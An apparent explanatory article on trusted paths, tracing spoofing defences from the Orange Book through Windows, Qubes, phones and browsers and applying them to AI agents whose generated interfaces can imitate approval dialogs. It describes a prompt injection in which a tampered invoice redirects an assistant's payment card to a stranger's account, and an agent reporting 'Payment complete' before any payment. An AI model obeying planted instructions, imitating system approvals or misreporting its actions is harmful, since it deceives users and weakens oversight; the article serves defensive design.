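# Trusted communication between users and systems when an AI generates the interface

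## What is a trusted path, and what changes when an AI writes the interface?

A trusted path is a way for a person and a computer system to communicate that other software can neither imitate nor tamper with. It assures a user that a password prompt comes from the operating system, and ensures that the password the system receives comes from the user. The idea got its name in American military computer security in the 1980s, and designers of operating systems, browsers and payment systems have worked on versions of it since. The problem is open again because AI models now compose parts of the screen themselves.

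Suppose a user asks an AI assistant in a chat application to pay a plumber's invoice for £180. The assistant responds with a card that shows the plumber's name, the amount, a small padlock and a "Confirm payment" button. A second panel then opens beside it, with the same rounded corners, name and amount, and asks for a fingerprint. The operating system drew this panel, and touching the sensor will move money. The card is only a picture with a button on it, which a language model generated a moment earlier. Because the two look so alike, the user may not be able to tell which one came from the operating system.

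Looking harder does not help much, because the model can copy any typeface, logo, wording or padlock icon that the real dialog uses. Position might help if the operating system reserved one part of the screen for itself and the user knew which part. The fingerprint request might help too, although a card can also display a picture of a fingerprint and the words "touch the sensor". This user can at least compare the two panels, but users usually see only one.

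The assistant in the example is an agent, an AI model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf. The chat application is the host, which runs or embeds the agent and displays its output. The card is part of a generated interface, meaning the cards, forms, pages or text that a model composes while the program runs. The fingerprint dialog belongs to the system interface, which the operating system, browser or host draws with its own code. Spoofing occurs when untrusted content imitates the system interface.

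### The definition and its history

The term "trusted path" comes from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), a standard for rating computers that handled classified information, known as the Orange Book. Its glossary describes a trusted path as a mechanism that lets a person at a terminal communicate directly with the trusted computing base, which is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Only the person or the trusted computing base can activate the trusted path, and untrusted software cannot imitate it. In the plumber example, the trusted computing base includes the operating system's payment code and the fingerprint reader, but it should not include the language model.

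The standard example of the danger is a fake login screen, where a program draws the usual prompt and collects the password. The Department of Defense ranked systems in classes of increasing strictness and required a trusted path from class B2 upward. At B2 the path was for initial login and authentication, and only the user could start the exchange. At B3, the next class, it had to be available whenever a user needed a definite connection to the trusted computing base, for instance to change security level, and had to be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". Operating systems met the login requirement with special keys that no application could intercept, the best known being Ctrl+Alt+Del.

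A user who presses a key reserved for reaching the system has strong grounds for thinking that whatever appears next comes from the system. When the system starts the exchange, the user has only the message itself to judge by. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards institute's catalogue of safeguards, includes a basic control that lets users call up the trusted path, at least for authentication. An enhancement covers paths that the system initiates and requires the source to be unmistakably recognisable to the user. NIST's two ways of achieving this are a region of the display that other applications cannot reach and an identifier that nobody can spoof.

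Agents mostly produce the harder case, in which the system goes first. When an agent reaches a step that needs permission, the user gets an approval request, a prompt to allow that particular action before the agent takes it. The user did not call for the prompt and may be doing something else. So the old B2 rule, under which the user always goes first, does not work for agents without changes.

The Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating security products, defines a trusted channel as a connection between a product and another trusted IT product, and a trusted path as a connection between a product and its users. Loose usage treats the two as synonyms, which hides the fact that encryption can secure the channel between a browser and a bank without making the customer any better informed. Ye and Smith (2002) observed in *Trusted Paths for Browsers* that security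 protocols usually end at a computer, whereas the services that depend on them usually end at a person. A browser can correctly verify the bank while the customer types a password into a fake copy of the bank's page.

### Three guarantees

For the plumber's payment to go as the user intends, three things have to be true.

1. What the user sees comes from the system.
2. The answer reaches the system as the user gave it, and it is the user's answer.
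3. The answer applies to the action shown, and to nothing else.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. If the display is false, the user answers a dialog that the system never drew, and anything typed into it, such as a card number, goes to whoever composed it. If the answer is false, the dialog is real but another program presses the button or alters the reply on its way. The Common Criteria definition covers this failure by requiring a trusted path to protect user responses from untrusted applications that might read or modify them. If the connection between answer and action is false, the dialog is real and the fingerprint is the user's own, but £1,800 goes to a different account because the system treated the fingerprint as permission for any payment rather than for the specific payment the user approved.

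The 1985 definition covers display and answer well enough but offers little on the third guarantee, binding, which means that an approval permits only the exact action that was displayed. This is probably because a login prompt presents only one thing to agree to. Payments made binding necessary, and European rules for remote payments tie the authentication code to the amount and payee that the payer sees, so that changing either one invalidates the code. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply this rule to agents and sort approval failures by whether the fault lies in what the person sees, what the person's device signs or what the system executes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approval design for agents, cites research in which the action a user approved differed from the action that ran.

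### Content and status

Ye and Smith, computer scientists at Dartmouth College, explained why spoofing undermines the first guarantee. When a user requests a page P, the browser draws content(P), which is whatever the page contains, and status(P), which is the browser's own report about the page, the server that sent it and the connection to that server. The status includes the address, the padlock and the certificate window. Everything on the screen is the output of one of these two functions, and nothing guarantees that their outputs look different.

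Spoofing is possible when the content of a forger's page overlaps substantially with the status information shown for a genuine page. This overlap depends on what a person perceives. A fake padlock that differs from the real one by a few pixels can still deceive users because the two look the same to them.

Suppose a browser shows a closed padlock only when the connection is encrypted. A bank's login page arrives over an encrypted connection, while a forger's copy arrives over an unencrypted one but includes a picture of a closed padlock where people expect the browser's padlock.

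| Page | status: drawn by the browser | content: drawn by the page | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's page | closed padlock | login form | padlock and login form |
| An honest unencrypted page | nothing | login form | login form |
| The forger's page | nothing | login form and a picture of a padlock | padlock and login form |

The bank's customer and the forger's victim see the same thing, even though the browser has reported correctly in every row. When listeners objected that a remote server could not make a browser display a false signal, Ye and Smith did not dispute this, but a server could still draw an imitation of the signal inside the page without making the browser break its rules.

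They built the attack to see how far it would go, using ordinary scripts in Netscape 4 on Linux and Internet Explorer 5.5 on Windows 98. Painting over the real address bar and lock icon failed, as did opening a new window with some of the browser's own elements switched off. The attack worked when they switched off all of those elements and filled the empty space with imitations. The false window showed the expected address, a lock and a convincing security warning. A user who clicked for more information saw the expected certificate, although everything the user typed was sent unencrypted. Browsers have changed a lot since then, but the argument does not depend on the details of those early versions.

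The model requires that content and status never overlap, even after human perception has blurred them, and that status never be empty. The table shows why the second requirement matters. On the forger's page the browser's own column is blank, so nothing on the screen contradicts the fake. If the browser always drew something there, the forged padlock would at least have to sit next to a genuine "not secure". Ye and Smith called this "the classic trusted path problem", with the browser now playing the role of the trusted computing base. Their remedy was a coloured window border that changed at random moments no server could predict.

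### What a generated interface does to the model

In an AI interface, the host takes the browser's place in the model. Content is whatever the agent composes, and status is whatever the host or operating system draws about the agent and its actions. But several of the model's assumptions about content no longer hold.

A web page's content comes from whoever runs the server, and a sensible user can learn to be wary of it. An approval card in a chat window comes from the user's own assistant, which the user chose and asked to do the job, and which has probably been right before, so being wary of it would seem odd. But the purpose of an approval is to check the agent's conduct. Kodathala and colleagues therefore treat the agent as untrusted, and note that it usually controls the chat or terminal where approvals appear.

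The terminal, here meaning a text window in which a coding agent and its user exchange lines, is the extreme case because content and status overlap almost completely. Both are lines of characters in the same column, so unless the host restricts what the agent may print, the agent can print something that reads like the host's own prompt. *Terminal Is All You Need* (2026) presents the terminal as a good medium for working with agents because one stream of text serves as conversation, explanation, record and approval mechanism, and a person can read all of it in order, which is a real advantage.

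Convincing imitation also used to take work. Ye and Smith filled their blank window piece by piece and tailored it to each browser and operating system. A model can now produce a custom interface from a one-sentence prompt. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) had a language model generate whole interfaces and found the results at least comparable to those of human experts in 50% of cases, though worse overall. The study measured quality, not resemblance to system dialogs, so it is only indirect evidence that content(P) now includes competent versions of almost any screen. The overlap can also be a design goal for hosts, since a card that uses the application's own typeface and buttons makes the product look tidier.

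A generated interface can also mislead users by accident, whereas the older threat model assumed an adversary who wanted to confuse them. An agent asked to help with a payment may compose something that looks like a payment dialog, or display "Payment complete" before any money has moved.

An adversary may still be involved, through prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of input, so it can treat text that someone has placed in an email, a web page or a document as an instruction. Suppose someone has tampered with the plumber's invoice, adding a line that tells any AI reading it that the bank details have changed. The assistant puts the new account number on its card, and the user sees a stranger's number in the assistant's voice and the host's typeface. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites several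 benchmarks that measure how untrusted content steers agents, along with a finding that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

Ye and Smith explicitly ignored pages that draw on several servers, but that simplification fails for generated cards, which normally have mixed authorship. The amount may come from the invoice, the wording from the model, the button from the host and the payee's name from the user's request, and the finished card doesn't show which part came from where. One response is to track the source of each part. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes INTACT, a system for agents that operate web pages. It records which party created or modified each page element and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party. That works on pages the agent reads, where the elements arrive separately, but labelling what the agent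 writes looks harder because a model blends its sources into new text.

Status has also changed. In a 2002 browser, it described which server the user was connected to and over what kind of connection. The user of an agent needs to know what is about to happen and whether anything is happening at all. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a paper on students' use of a general-purpose agent, recommends that agents visually distinguish the analysis they offer from the actions they carry out, with a preview and a confirmation step for actions. This is the right distinction, but if the agent draws it, the distinction is only content, and a mistaken or compromised agent can get it wrong. Only the host or the underlying operating system can make the distinction part of status.

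## How did operating systems let users reach the real system?

Operating systems first faced this problem at the login screen. In the classic attack, called login spoofing, someone signs in to a shared computer, starts a program that draws a fake login prompt and walks away. The next person types a name and password. The program saves both, reports a wrong password and quits, which brings back the real prompt. The victim logs in on the second try and assumes the first failed because of a typing mistake. Today a full-screen web page can imitate a login screen in the same way, and the attacker doesn't need physical access to the computer.

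### Keys that no program can intercept

The oldest defence is the reserved key or key combination, called a secure attention key, which works in four steps.

1. The user presses the keys, whatever is on the screen.
2. The keystrokes reach the kernel, the core of the operating system that deals directly with the hardware. The kernel recognises the combination and does not pass it to any application.
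3. The system stops every program that could be posing as the login screen, or moves it out of the way.
4. The genuine login screen appears, and the user types the password.

A fake login program can copy the real screen exactly, but it cannot keep control of the keyboard when the user presses a key combination reserved by the operating system. PLATO, a computer-based teaching system, used Shift+Stop this way in the 1970s, before the Orange Book named the idea "trusted path". Windows NT made the practice familiar by asking office workers to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before they signed in.

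The weak point is step 1. Morton (2001), in *Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling*, wrote that users "need to be taught to enter this key sequence before they log in". A forger's best attack is therefore to draw a password box without asking for the keys. A user in a hurry will probably miss the omission and type the password. So users have to remember to press the keys every time before logging in, and to treat any login box that appears before they have done so as a warning sign.

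The early Linux version also caused technical problems because it killed every program that had the console (the machine's basic text screen) open. Lennart Poettering, a developer of systemd (the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems), pointed out that this could include the first process, on which everything else depends. If that process was writing a status message when the user pressed the keys, the whole machine went down. A hostile user with access to the console could also get around the key fairly easily by reopening the console after the kill.

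Version 257 of systemd, released in December 2024, added a replacement. A background service watches the keyboard for Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc, whichever session is in front. When it detects the combination, it signals the display manager, the program that draws the login screen, to switch to that screen. The user's session keeps running but loses control of the keyboard, mouse and screen. Users can now check a vague suspicion without losing any work, which makes it much easier to check habitually.

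In exchange, the trusted computing base grows. The old key relied on the kernel, whereas the new one also relies on the systemd service, its message system and the display manager. When a reader asked whether the message system was robust enough, Poettering replied that a Linux machine on which it had failed would have bigger problems. The keys bring up a login screen only if the desktop's display manager supports the signal, as GNOME's has since version 47.

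### The Windows secure desktop

A secure attention key suits an exchange that the user starts. Windows also needed a way to handle a program that requests more rights while the user is doing other work. Under User Account Control, introduced in Windows Vista, even an administrator's programs run with ordinary rights, and Windows shows an elevation prompt when one needs administrator rights.

According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, Windows shows its permission prompt on a separate secure desktop that only Windows processes can access. The user's own desktop appears dimmed behind it, and the user must answer Yes or No before doing anything else. Windows then switches back to the user's desktop.

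Because of this isolation, an ordinary program can neither draw over the real prompt nor press its buttons. Microsoft's *User Account Control* reference page for the setting describes how, without it, malware could hide the real mouse pointer and draw a false one some distance away, so that a user who seems to be pointing at a harmless spot is really pointing at the Allow button.

The dimming is much weaker evidence than the isolation. A program can copy the user's desktop, darken the copy, fill the screen with it and draw a prompt on top. Microsoft accepts that malware can imitate the secure desktop, and says that the damage depends on what the prompt asks for. If the genuine prompt asks only for Yes or No, clicking the imitation achieves nothing, because the fake button is not connected to the part of Windows that grants the rights. If the genuine prompt asks for a password, the imitation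 may collect it for the attacker to use, and researchers have tried this attack on real participants with some success. A plain confirmation is therefore safer than a password against imitation, although a password protects better against someone who finds the computer unlocked.

Users and administrators can weaken these protections. A policy setting can turn off the secure desktop, and a slider offers four levels of notification, one of which keeps the prompt but doesn't dim the screen. At the lowest level, Never notify, Windows approves every administrator's request without asking and refuses every standard user's. Another policy lets certain accessibility programs turn off the secure desktop for standard users' prompts. The US Defense Department's May 2026 baseline for Windows 11 requires Windows to prompt administrators for consent on the secure desktop and counts any other configuration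 as a fault (STIG Viewer, *User Account Control must prompt administrators for consent on the secure desktop*, 2026).

People had reasons to turn off the secure desktop. Microsoft's *UAC Improvements in Release Candidate 1 (RC1) and Video*, written while Vista was still in testing, mentions many complaints about the short delay when the screen switched. Users also cannot paste from the clipboard on the secure desktop, which is inconvenient for anyone with a long password. According to heise online's *Microsoft security function "Administrator Protection" can now be tried out*, Microsoft later stopped classing User Account Control as a security function and weakened it so much that Windows sometimes gave malware administrator rights automatically.

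The planned successor, Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, is stricter. The user must pass a Windows Hello check, such as a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, for every administrative task. Windows then creates the administrator rights under a hidden account and destroys them when the program finishes. Microsoft commits to fixing reported bypasses as security bugs. The design reduces compatibility because programs running with these rights lose access to the user's network drives, saved sign-ins and settings. Microsoft listed the feature in an October 2025 update, then reverted it and postponed the release.

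With either version, the user has to recall what they were doing just before the screen dimmed and read the name of the program. The secure desktop is good evidence that Windows drew the prompt, but not that the program requesting the rights is harmless.

### Labelled windows

Both mechanisms so far interrupt the user, which is tolerable a few times a day. Intelligence analysts, however, kept material of several classifications open side by side and had to know each window's classification at every moment. In the 1980s the US Defense Intelligence Agency specified a computer for them, the compartmented mode workstation. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, developed the requirements. *Compartmented mode workstation* (Berger, Picciotto and colleagues, 1990) described a prototype meant to show that a machine could meet those requirements and still be useful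 for daily work. The agency later dropped the programme, but Nextgov's *Compartmented Mode Workstations still in demand for secure applications* (1996) reported that companies were still making the machines and selling them to the Defense Department.

A later, similar system, Oracle's Trusted Extensions for the Solaris operating system, shows how the screen worked. Every window has a coloured stripe above its title bar that shows its classification. The system also reserves a strip of the screen, the trusted stripe, which no window can cover or move, as Oracle's *Visible Features of Trusted Extensions* (2017) explains. When the user interacts with the trusted computing base, for instance to change a password, a special symbol appears at the left of the strip. Otherwise the strip shows the label of the active window.

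The window labels prevent a program running at one classification from passing its window off as belonging to another, which could lead an analyst to type secret material into an unclassified document. The strip lets users detect a forged system dialog. A program can draw a perfect copy of the trusted symbol inside its own window but not in the strip, so a password dialog is fake if the symbol is missing from the strip. The strip is the reserved region that NIST's catalogue recommends, and it works because the user judges the symbol by its position.

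The strip permanently takes up part of the screen, and users need some training, which includes learning to notice when something is missing. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris User's Guide* tells users to call the administrator at once if the symbol is missing during a security-related action. It also says the strip must not appear during login or while the screen is locked, presumably because the strip belongs to a session in progress. A login screen with the strip above it is therefore probably an ordinary window. This rule can help users detect login spoofing, but a user who has forgotten it might well find the strip reassuring.

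Qubes OS, a desktop system for people with high security needs, uses the same idea today. It runs groups of applications in separate virtual machines (computers simulated in software) called qubes. The user might keep a blue qube for work and a red one for random web browsing. Applications in a qube draw into memory, never on the real screen. A privileged part of the system, dom0 by default, then displays the result in a window with a frame in the qube's colour and the qube's name at the start of the title. According to Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization*, this is meant to stop a hostile qube from stealing a password by painting a window that seems to belong to another qube or to the system.

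Qubes also protects the user's answers. Keystrokes go only to the qube whose window is in use, and no qube can read or simulate keystrokes in another. To copy text between qubes, the user presses Ctrl+Shift+C in one window and Ctrl+Shift+V in the other. The trusted side intercepts both combinations, so no application can start a copy by itself. These are in effect secure attention keys that people press many times a day to do their work, which seems a better way to form a habit than a security rule.

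Guaranteeing a frame around every window is difficult because menus and tooltips are windows too, and ordinary window managers leave them unframed. In Qubes the window manager frames normal windows, and a second component draws a thin frame around menus. Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 072* (2021) disclosed that a hostile qube could change a window's type when the two components classified it differently, so that neither drew a frame. The qube could then paint a frame in a more trusted colour along the inside edge of the window and ask for a passphrase. Another variant used a child window to cover the genuine frame. The developers fixed the flaws by preventing windows from changing type once they are visible or have child windows, with one narrow exception. The flaws illustrate Ye and Smith's requirement that status must never be empty, since the fake frame was convincing only when the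 real one was not visible.

Qubes users have to sort their work into compartments, remember what each colour stands for and look at the frame before typing anything valuable. The colour also identifies only the compartment, so malware that takes over the work qube can imitate any other program in it, and the frame will still be the correct blue.

### Phones

A phone has little room for permanent frames, and an application normally fills nearly all of the screen. The most common attack of the smartphone era used an overlay, a window that one app draws on top of another. Android Developers, Google's documentation site, describes two forms. In full occlusion, the overlay covers a sensitive button but lets the user's tap pass through to it, so a person who taps "Play" in a game may be pressing "Allow" underneath. In partial occlusion, the overlay leaves the button visible but hides what surrounds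 it, for instance by covering the question above a genuine "Confirm" button with a harmless one.

Google has closed these gaps gradually. Since Android 6, an app has needed the user's explicit permission to draw over other apps. Since Android 12, the system has by default blocked taps that pass through another app's overlay. According to Android Developers, however, for apps with that permission and for window animations, the block applies only to layers at least 80% opaque. Android 12 also lets an app hide other apps' overlays while its own window is showing. Apps with accessibility permission can read and operate other apps on behalf of disabled users. Android 16 lets developers block these apps from accessing sensitive parts of a screen unless the apps declare themselves as accessibility tools.

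There is still no default protection against partial occlusion, so each developer has to write code that rejects taps on a partly covered window. According to Guardsquare's *Hide non-system overlays*, hiding overlays doesn't protect against another app opening its own full-screen page in front of the genuine one. This is login spoofing again, on a device with no permanent strip or frame to expose it. Users have to be wary of granting overlay and accessibility permissions, which many legitimate apps also request, and remember how a password page came to be on the screen. Going to the home screen and opening the app afresh is the closest thing to a secure attention key on a phone, since apps normally can't capture the home gesture.

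Phones have made more use of a different kind of security indicator, a coloured dot that shows when an app is using the camera or microphone. Apple introduced these dots in 2020 with iOS 14, green for the camera and orange for the microphone. Apps can't control them. According to AppleInsider, iOS notifies SpringBoard, the program that runs the home screen and status bar, and SpringBoard draws the dot.

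That arrangement is adequate against apps but not against an attacker who has taken over the system. In February 2026 the security company Jamf published *How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators*, an analysis of Predator, commercial spyware that The Record's *Predator spyware can turn off Apple indicators* links to the surveillance of politicians and activists. Once Predator has compromised an iPhone, it tampers with a single SpringBoard function that handles sensor activity. The recording dot then never appears, and the phone otherwise behaves normally.

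On newer devices, Apple has moved the drawing of the dot out of the main operating system. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light*, added to its security guide in March 2026, covers the MacBook Neo, a laptop without a separate camera light. Apple designed the machine so that untrusted software, even with kernel privileges, cannot use the camera without lighting the indicator on the screen. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026) quotes the developer Guilherme Rambo, who explains that the indicator's code runs in an exclave, a small isolated operating system beside the main one, and draws the light directly onto the screen hardware. Rambo considers this almost as secure as a physical light and says that it protects the microphone indicator too.

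The M4 iPad Pro was the first device with this design, and the iPhone 16 has it too, as BGR's *iPhone 16 Got A Big Privacy Upgrade That No One Was Expecting* reported. Predator's method should fail on these devices, because tampering with SpringBoard cannot remove a dot that SpringBoard does not draw. In Orange Book terms, Apple has taken the kernel out of the trusted computing base for this one signal. The design would be hard to extend to most other indicators, since a dot conveys one fact and an approval request has to display names, amounts and text. The protection also needs special hardware, and the user still has to notice a small dot and ask whether anything should be recording.

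### What desktop applications still lack

Nearly all these mechanisms serve the operating system itself, and an ordinary desktop application that guards secrets, such as a password manager, cannot use most of them. In *Vault Raider*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Infantino, Ali and colleagues reported attacks on five password managers: 1Password, Keeper, LastPass, KeePassXC and MacPass. They tested each one on macOS, Windows and Linux where a version existed, using invented accounts. They assumed that the user had installed a malicious app without administrator rights and that the password manager was running and unlocked.

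1Password on macOS had the best defences. To attack it, a malicious app shows something unremarkable, such as a video player, and simulates the keyboard shortcut for Quick Access, 1Password's search window for stored logins. 1Password responds because it does not distinguish simulated key presses from real ones. In macOS, windows on higher levels cover those on lower ones. Quick Access sits on the level for pop-up menus, so the malicious app raises its own window to the higher level for screen savers. While the video covers Quick Access, the app searches for accounts and copies the logins into hidden fields.

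This took 11 seconds for each username and password. A one-time code added about four seconds, within the 30 seconds or more that such codes usually remain valid. 1Password's main autofill feature checks the developer's signature on the receiving app and whether the app's identifier belongs to that developer, but Quick Access skipped these checks.

The researchers also got past an approval request. When a program first uses 1Password's command-line tool, a window asks the user to authorise access. The malicious app covered this genuine window so that the user didn't see it, then simulated the user's approval. Within about three seconds it had the master password and the secret key, which together are enough to rebuild the user's vault on another computer.

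On Windows the attack needed no special permission, because any app may simulate keystrokes and move other programs' windows. The researchers moved 1Password's Quick Access window off the screen, where it kept working, and 1Password reopened it there the next time. Several password managers on Windows also used the receiving window's title, which any program can change, to decide where to send a password. The attacks also worked on Linux, but the researchers could not hide them, because its window system, the plainest of the three, had no higher window level to exploit and kept windows inside the visible screen. Users therefore had the best chance of noticing the attacks on Linux.

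The macOS attack depends on the user granting the malicious app the Accessibility permission. The researchers defend this assumption with a survey of the 100 most popular free apps in Apple's store, which found that about 20% request that permission. The attack did not cover Keychain, Apple's own password store, because Keychain typically releases a password only after the user responds to a system dialog.

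Infantino and colleagues propose that managers move their windows to the highest available level and that Windows block attempts to place windows off the screen. They built prototype tools that warn the user when software simulates a key press. A blanket ban on simulated key presses would break accessibility tools and MacPass, which types passwords by simulating key presses.

All the vendors acknowledged the findings, and Keeper and MacPass began work on fixes. 1Password said it wanted to add defences but was "really restricted by the platform as to what defences we can deploy". Most chat clients and code editors that host agents are ordinary desktop applications too, and their approval windows face the same restriction.

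## How did browsers separate their own interface from web pages?

A browser is an ordinary desktop application, but it displays content from strangers in its own window all day. Switching to a protected screen, as Windows does for permission prompts, would be too disruptive, so browser makers divided the window instead. The browser draws the strip along the top, which holds the tabs, buttons and address bar, and the web page draws everything below. Security engineers call the boundary the line of death. Eric Lawrence, a Microsoft manager who worked on Internet Explorer and later Edge, explains the idea in *The Line of Death*, a post on his blog, text/plain. Users are supposed to be safe as long as they trust only what is above the line.

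A page can imitate anything the browser draws, so users have to judge what is genuine by which side of the line between the browser's interface and the page it appears on. Solaris users rely on position in the same way with the trusted stripe, but Oracle's manuals explained the stripe, whereas browsers never point out the line. The browser's side also contains words and pictures that the site chose.

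### What a site controls above the line

Lawrence divides the window into four zones.

| Zone | What appears there | Who chooses it | How far to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Icon and page title in the tab | The site | Not at all |
| 2 | Domain name in the address bar | The site's owner, who registered it | It identifies the site on an encrypted connection, but the name may mislead |
| 3 | The rest of the address | The site | Not at all |
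| 4 | The page | The site | Not at all |

A forger can give a fake bank page the bank's logo and name, and the browser will display both in the tab. The domain name is harder to abuse, and some security professionals call it the only trustworthy part of an address. But anyone can register a domain that joins a payment company's name to the word "account", and the browser will correctly display that misleading name. A forger can also put the company's real address after the slash, in Zone 3. This is less convincing but harder to block, because text after the slash doesn't appear in the domain name system or in the public logs of website certificates.

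Lawrence's *Security Surfaces* (text/plain, 2025) describes another weakness of the address bar. The bar shows which site the user is on, but it also displays the full address, most of which has no bearing on security, and accepts typing. Suppose a page persuades the user to drag a link to Google into the bar. The bar then shows Google's address as if the user had typed it, but the browser doesn't go there until the user presses Enter. The page can now change its appearance to imitate Google's, so that the real address bar shows Google's address above a fake page.

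The address bar must also show something while the browser moves from one page to the next. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed three serious bugs of roughly this kind on iPhones within three weeks in early 2026. On 9 February, Mozilla (2026) reported that a script could interrupt a new tab as it loaded, leaving a trusted domain in the address bar above the attacker's page. On 20 February it fixed a bug that let scripts make the address bar and the page mismatch before the server had responded. On 2 March it fixed another that made its separate Focus browser display a trusted domain without the user doing anything. Users are usually advised to check the domain name, but that would not have helped in any of these cases.

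### Why nothing below the line is reliable

Some of the browser's own messages do not fit in the strip and have to extend down over the page. Chrome used to give these panels a small notch that reached above the line, where no page can draw. Lawrence thought the notch was too subtle and expected most users to be fooled by a copy drawn just below the line. Some sites did draw such copies on fake permission prompts. Chrome had dropped the notch by version 70.

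A site can use a fake permission prompt to avoid losing its chance to show the real one. Once a user clicks Block on a real prompt, the browser stops that site from asking again. Clicking a fake prompt grants nothing, but the site can show it as often as it likes and trigger the real prompt only after the user clicks Allow on the fake.

Even genuine browser messages are unreliable when they appear in the part of the window where web pages can draw. When the mouse rests on a link, Chrome and Edge show its destination in a small bubble at the bottom left of the window. A page can draw an identical bubble in the same place. It can also change the link's destination as the user clicks, after the real bubble has shown the original one. Lawrence therefore concludes that users cannot rely on the bubble for security decisions.

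Applications that run inside a web page need their own boundary between their interface and untrusted content, and they often put that boundary in the wrong place. Lawrence's example is Outlook.com, which displayed its trusted-sender notice in the same area as the message, so phishers put the same notice at the top of their emails. Many AI chat windows similarly show the host's notices in the same column as the agent's output.

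### Where the line disappears

In a picture-in-picture attack, the page contains an image of an entire browser window, including tabs, address bar and padlock. The real boundary between the browser's interface and the page is still at the top of the real window, but the user is looking at the top of the fake one. A user can test a suspicious window by trying to drag it beyond the edge of the page, since an image can't leave the page, but someone who thinks the window is genuine has no reason to try.

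Lawrence learned how convincing this can be in 2007, when browsers were about to give special treatment to Extended Validation certificates, which sites obtain after stricter identity checks. A large financial company was considering selling them, but thought picture-in-picture was a fatal flaw. Lawrence told the company's visiting representatives that the attack was not very plausible. They then showed him a colour print that they had passed around their whole information security department, where nobody had recognised the attack. Lawrence spotted it at once because the outer window had the transparent style of Windows Vista and the inner one the style of Windows XP. This is an anecdote about a single printout.

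Full-screen mode removes the visible boundary between the browser's interface and the page. Browsers let a script enlarge a page to fill the screen, which is useful for films and games, but the page can then draw a fake desktop with a browser window on it. When a page enters full screen, Chrome shows an animation and a short notice that Esc exits. The *Chrome Fullscreen Security FAQ*, from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome and Edge are built, acknowledges that users may have trouble telling whether they are in full screen, because the site controls every pixel.

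Esc is the browser's closest equivalent to a secure attention key. According to Chromium, users can always leave full screen by continuing to press it, although a single press may only close a menu or dialog. But after the first press, a page can draw a fake browser window that makes it look as if the user has already left full screen, so the user has no reason to press again.

Microsoft went further with the full-screen version of Internet Explorer in Windows 8, which hid the browser's interface most of the time. Lawrence asked for a permanent badge in the bottom right corner, showing the site and a lock, but colleagues overruled him. A security tester at Microsoft then built a visually perfect copy of PayPal. It intercepted the gestures that normally revealed the browser's interface and showed false indicators in response.

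A website can offer to be installed as an app that opens in its own window. Since version 105, Edge has let these apps draw almost the whole window, including most of the title bar. Lawrence is less worried about them because an attacker must first persuade the user to install the app, and an attacker who can do that could probably get the user to do something worse.

Browser makers keep adding ways for pages to display content outside their own area. One, called Document Picture-in-Picture, lets a page open a small window that stays on top of others. In a design review for the web standards body W3C, Verou (2023) welcomed the specification's new language about spoofing but remained concerned that other browser makers did not support the feature and that advertisers might misuse it.

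### Borders that change at random

All these attacks use pictures, and a forger can copy any fixed marking into a picture. Ye and Smith reached this conclusion after considering several simpler designs. Stopping sites from hiding the address bar would have annoyed the owners of sites that relied on plain pop-up windows, and a forger could still show a picture of a fake bar. Genuine browser windows could have had a border in a special colour, but a page could contain a picture of a window with that border. Ye and Smith also considered a separate label area like the one on compartmented mode workstations, but worried that users would look there only after clicking.

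Their answer, synchronized random dynamic boundaries, works as follows.

1. The browser gives each window a thick border, orange if everything inside comes from the browser and blue if any of it comes from a server.
2. The border has two styles, which make its edge look either raised or sunken.
3. Every half second the browser checks a random bit, a value of 0 or 1, and sets every border to the matching style.
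4. A small reference window, open from the moment the browser starts, shows the current style.

A genuine browser message therefore has an orange border that changes in time with the reference window. A forger can draw a moving orange border, but a web page cannot read the random bit and has to guess it each time. Over *t* seconds, the chance of guessing all 2*t* bits is 1 in 2^(2*t*), or 1 in 1,024 over five seconds. This assumes the user compares every change, however, and in the prototype the borders changed up to about a second apart.

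Ye and Smith built the design into Mozilla, the open-source browser that preceded Firefox, and found that some of its warning windows froze the borders of all the others. A forger could exploit this, because users might not notice that a fake border was out of step while the genuine ones stood still. Ye and Smith therefore added the reference window as a separate program that kept running when the borders froze.

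With the sociologist Denise Anthony, they tested the borders on 37 students, 22 of them in computer science or engineering. The students got a handout and a five-to-ten-minute briefing on certificates and the new borders. To check that they were connected to their email server, they then looked at each window for five seconds and answered questions about it. Some windows had the correct orange, synchronised border. Others had an orange border that stood still or changed at the wrong moments, or a blue border. For comparison, the researchers tried a version of the workstation approach, in which the reference window changed colour as the mouse passed over a window.

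| What the students compared | Recognised the trusted window | Recognised the untrusted window |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate window and main browser window | 70% | 87% |
| Warning window and reference window | 89% | 89% |
| Reference window's colour, with the mouse over the warning | 81% | Not tested |

Students were significantly more accurate with the reference window than when they compared the certificate window with the main browser window, but its advantage over the workstation approach was not statistically significant. The results are good for a signal people had learned minutes earlier. But these students knew they were being tested on borders and had no other task, and they still missed about one untrusted window in nine. Only 25% said they always checked a browser's security features before submitting private information. Ye and Smith called for studies of people under a stressful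 deadline, and of whether people would leave the borders switched on.

No major browser adopted the borders, perhaps partly because they were hard to maintain. Mozilla 1.0 no longer recognised the tag that marked windows with outside content, so the researchers had to rework the code. A new feature let sites open windows with no border at all, and scripts with a digital signature could ask the user for extra privileges and then read the random bit. Appearance probably mattered too, since the design put thick, moving borders around every window at a time when browser makers wanted to give pages more room.

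### Secrets shared with the user

A border that changes at random works because the forger cannot predict it. Other remedies rely on something the forger doesn't know, usually because the user chose it.

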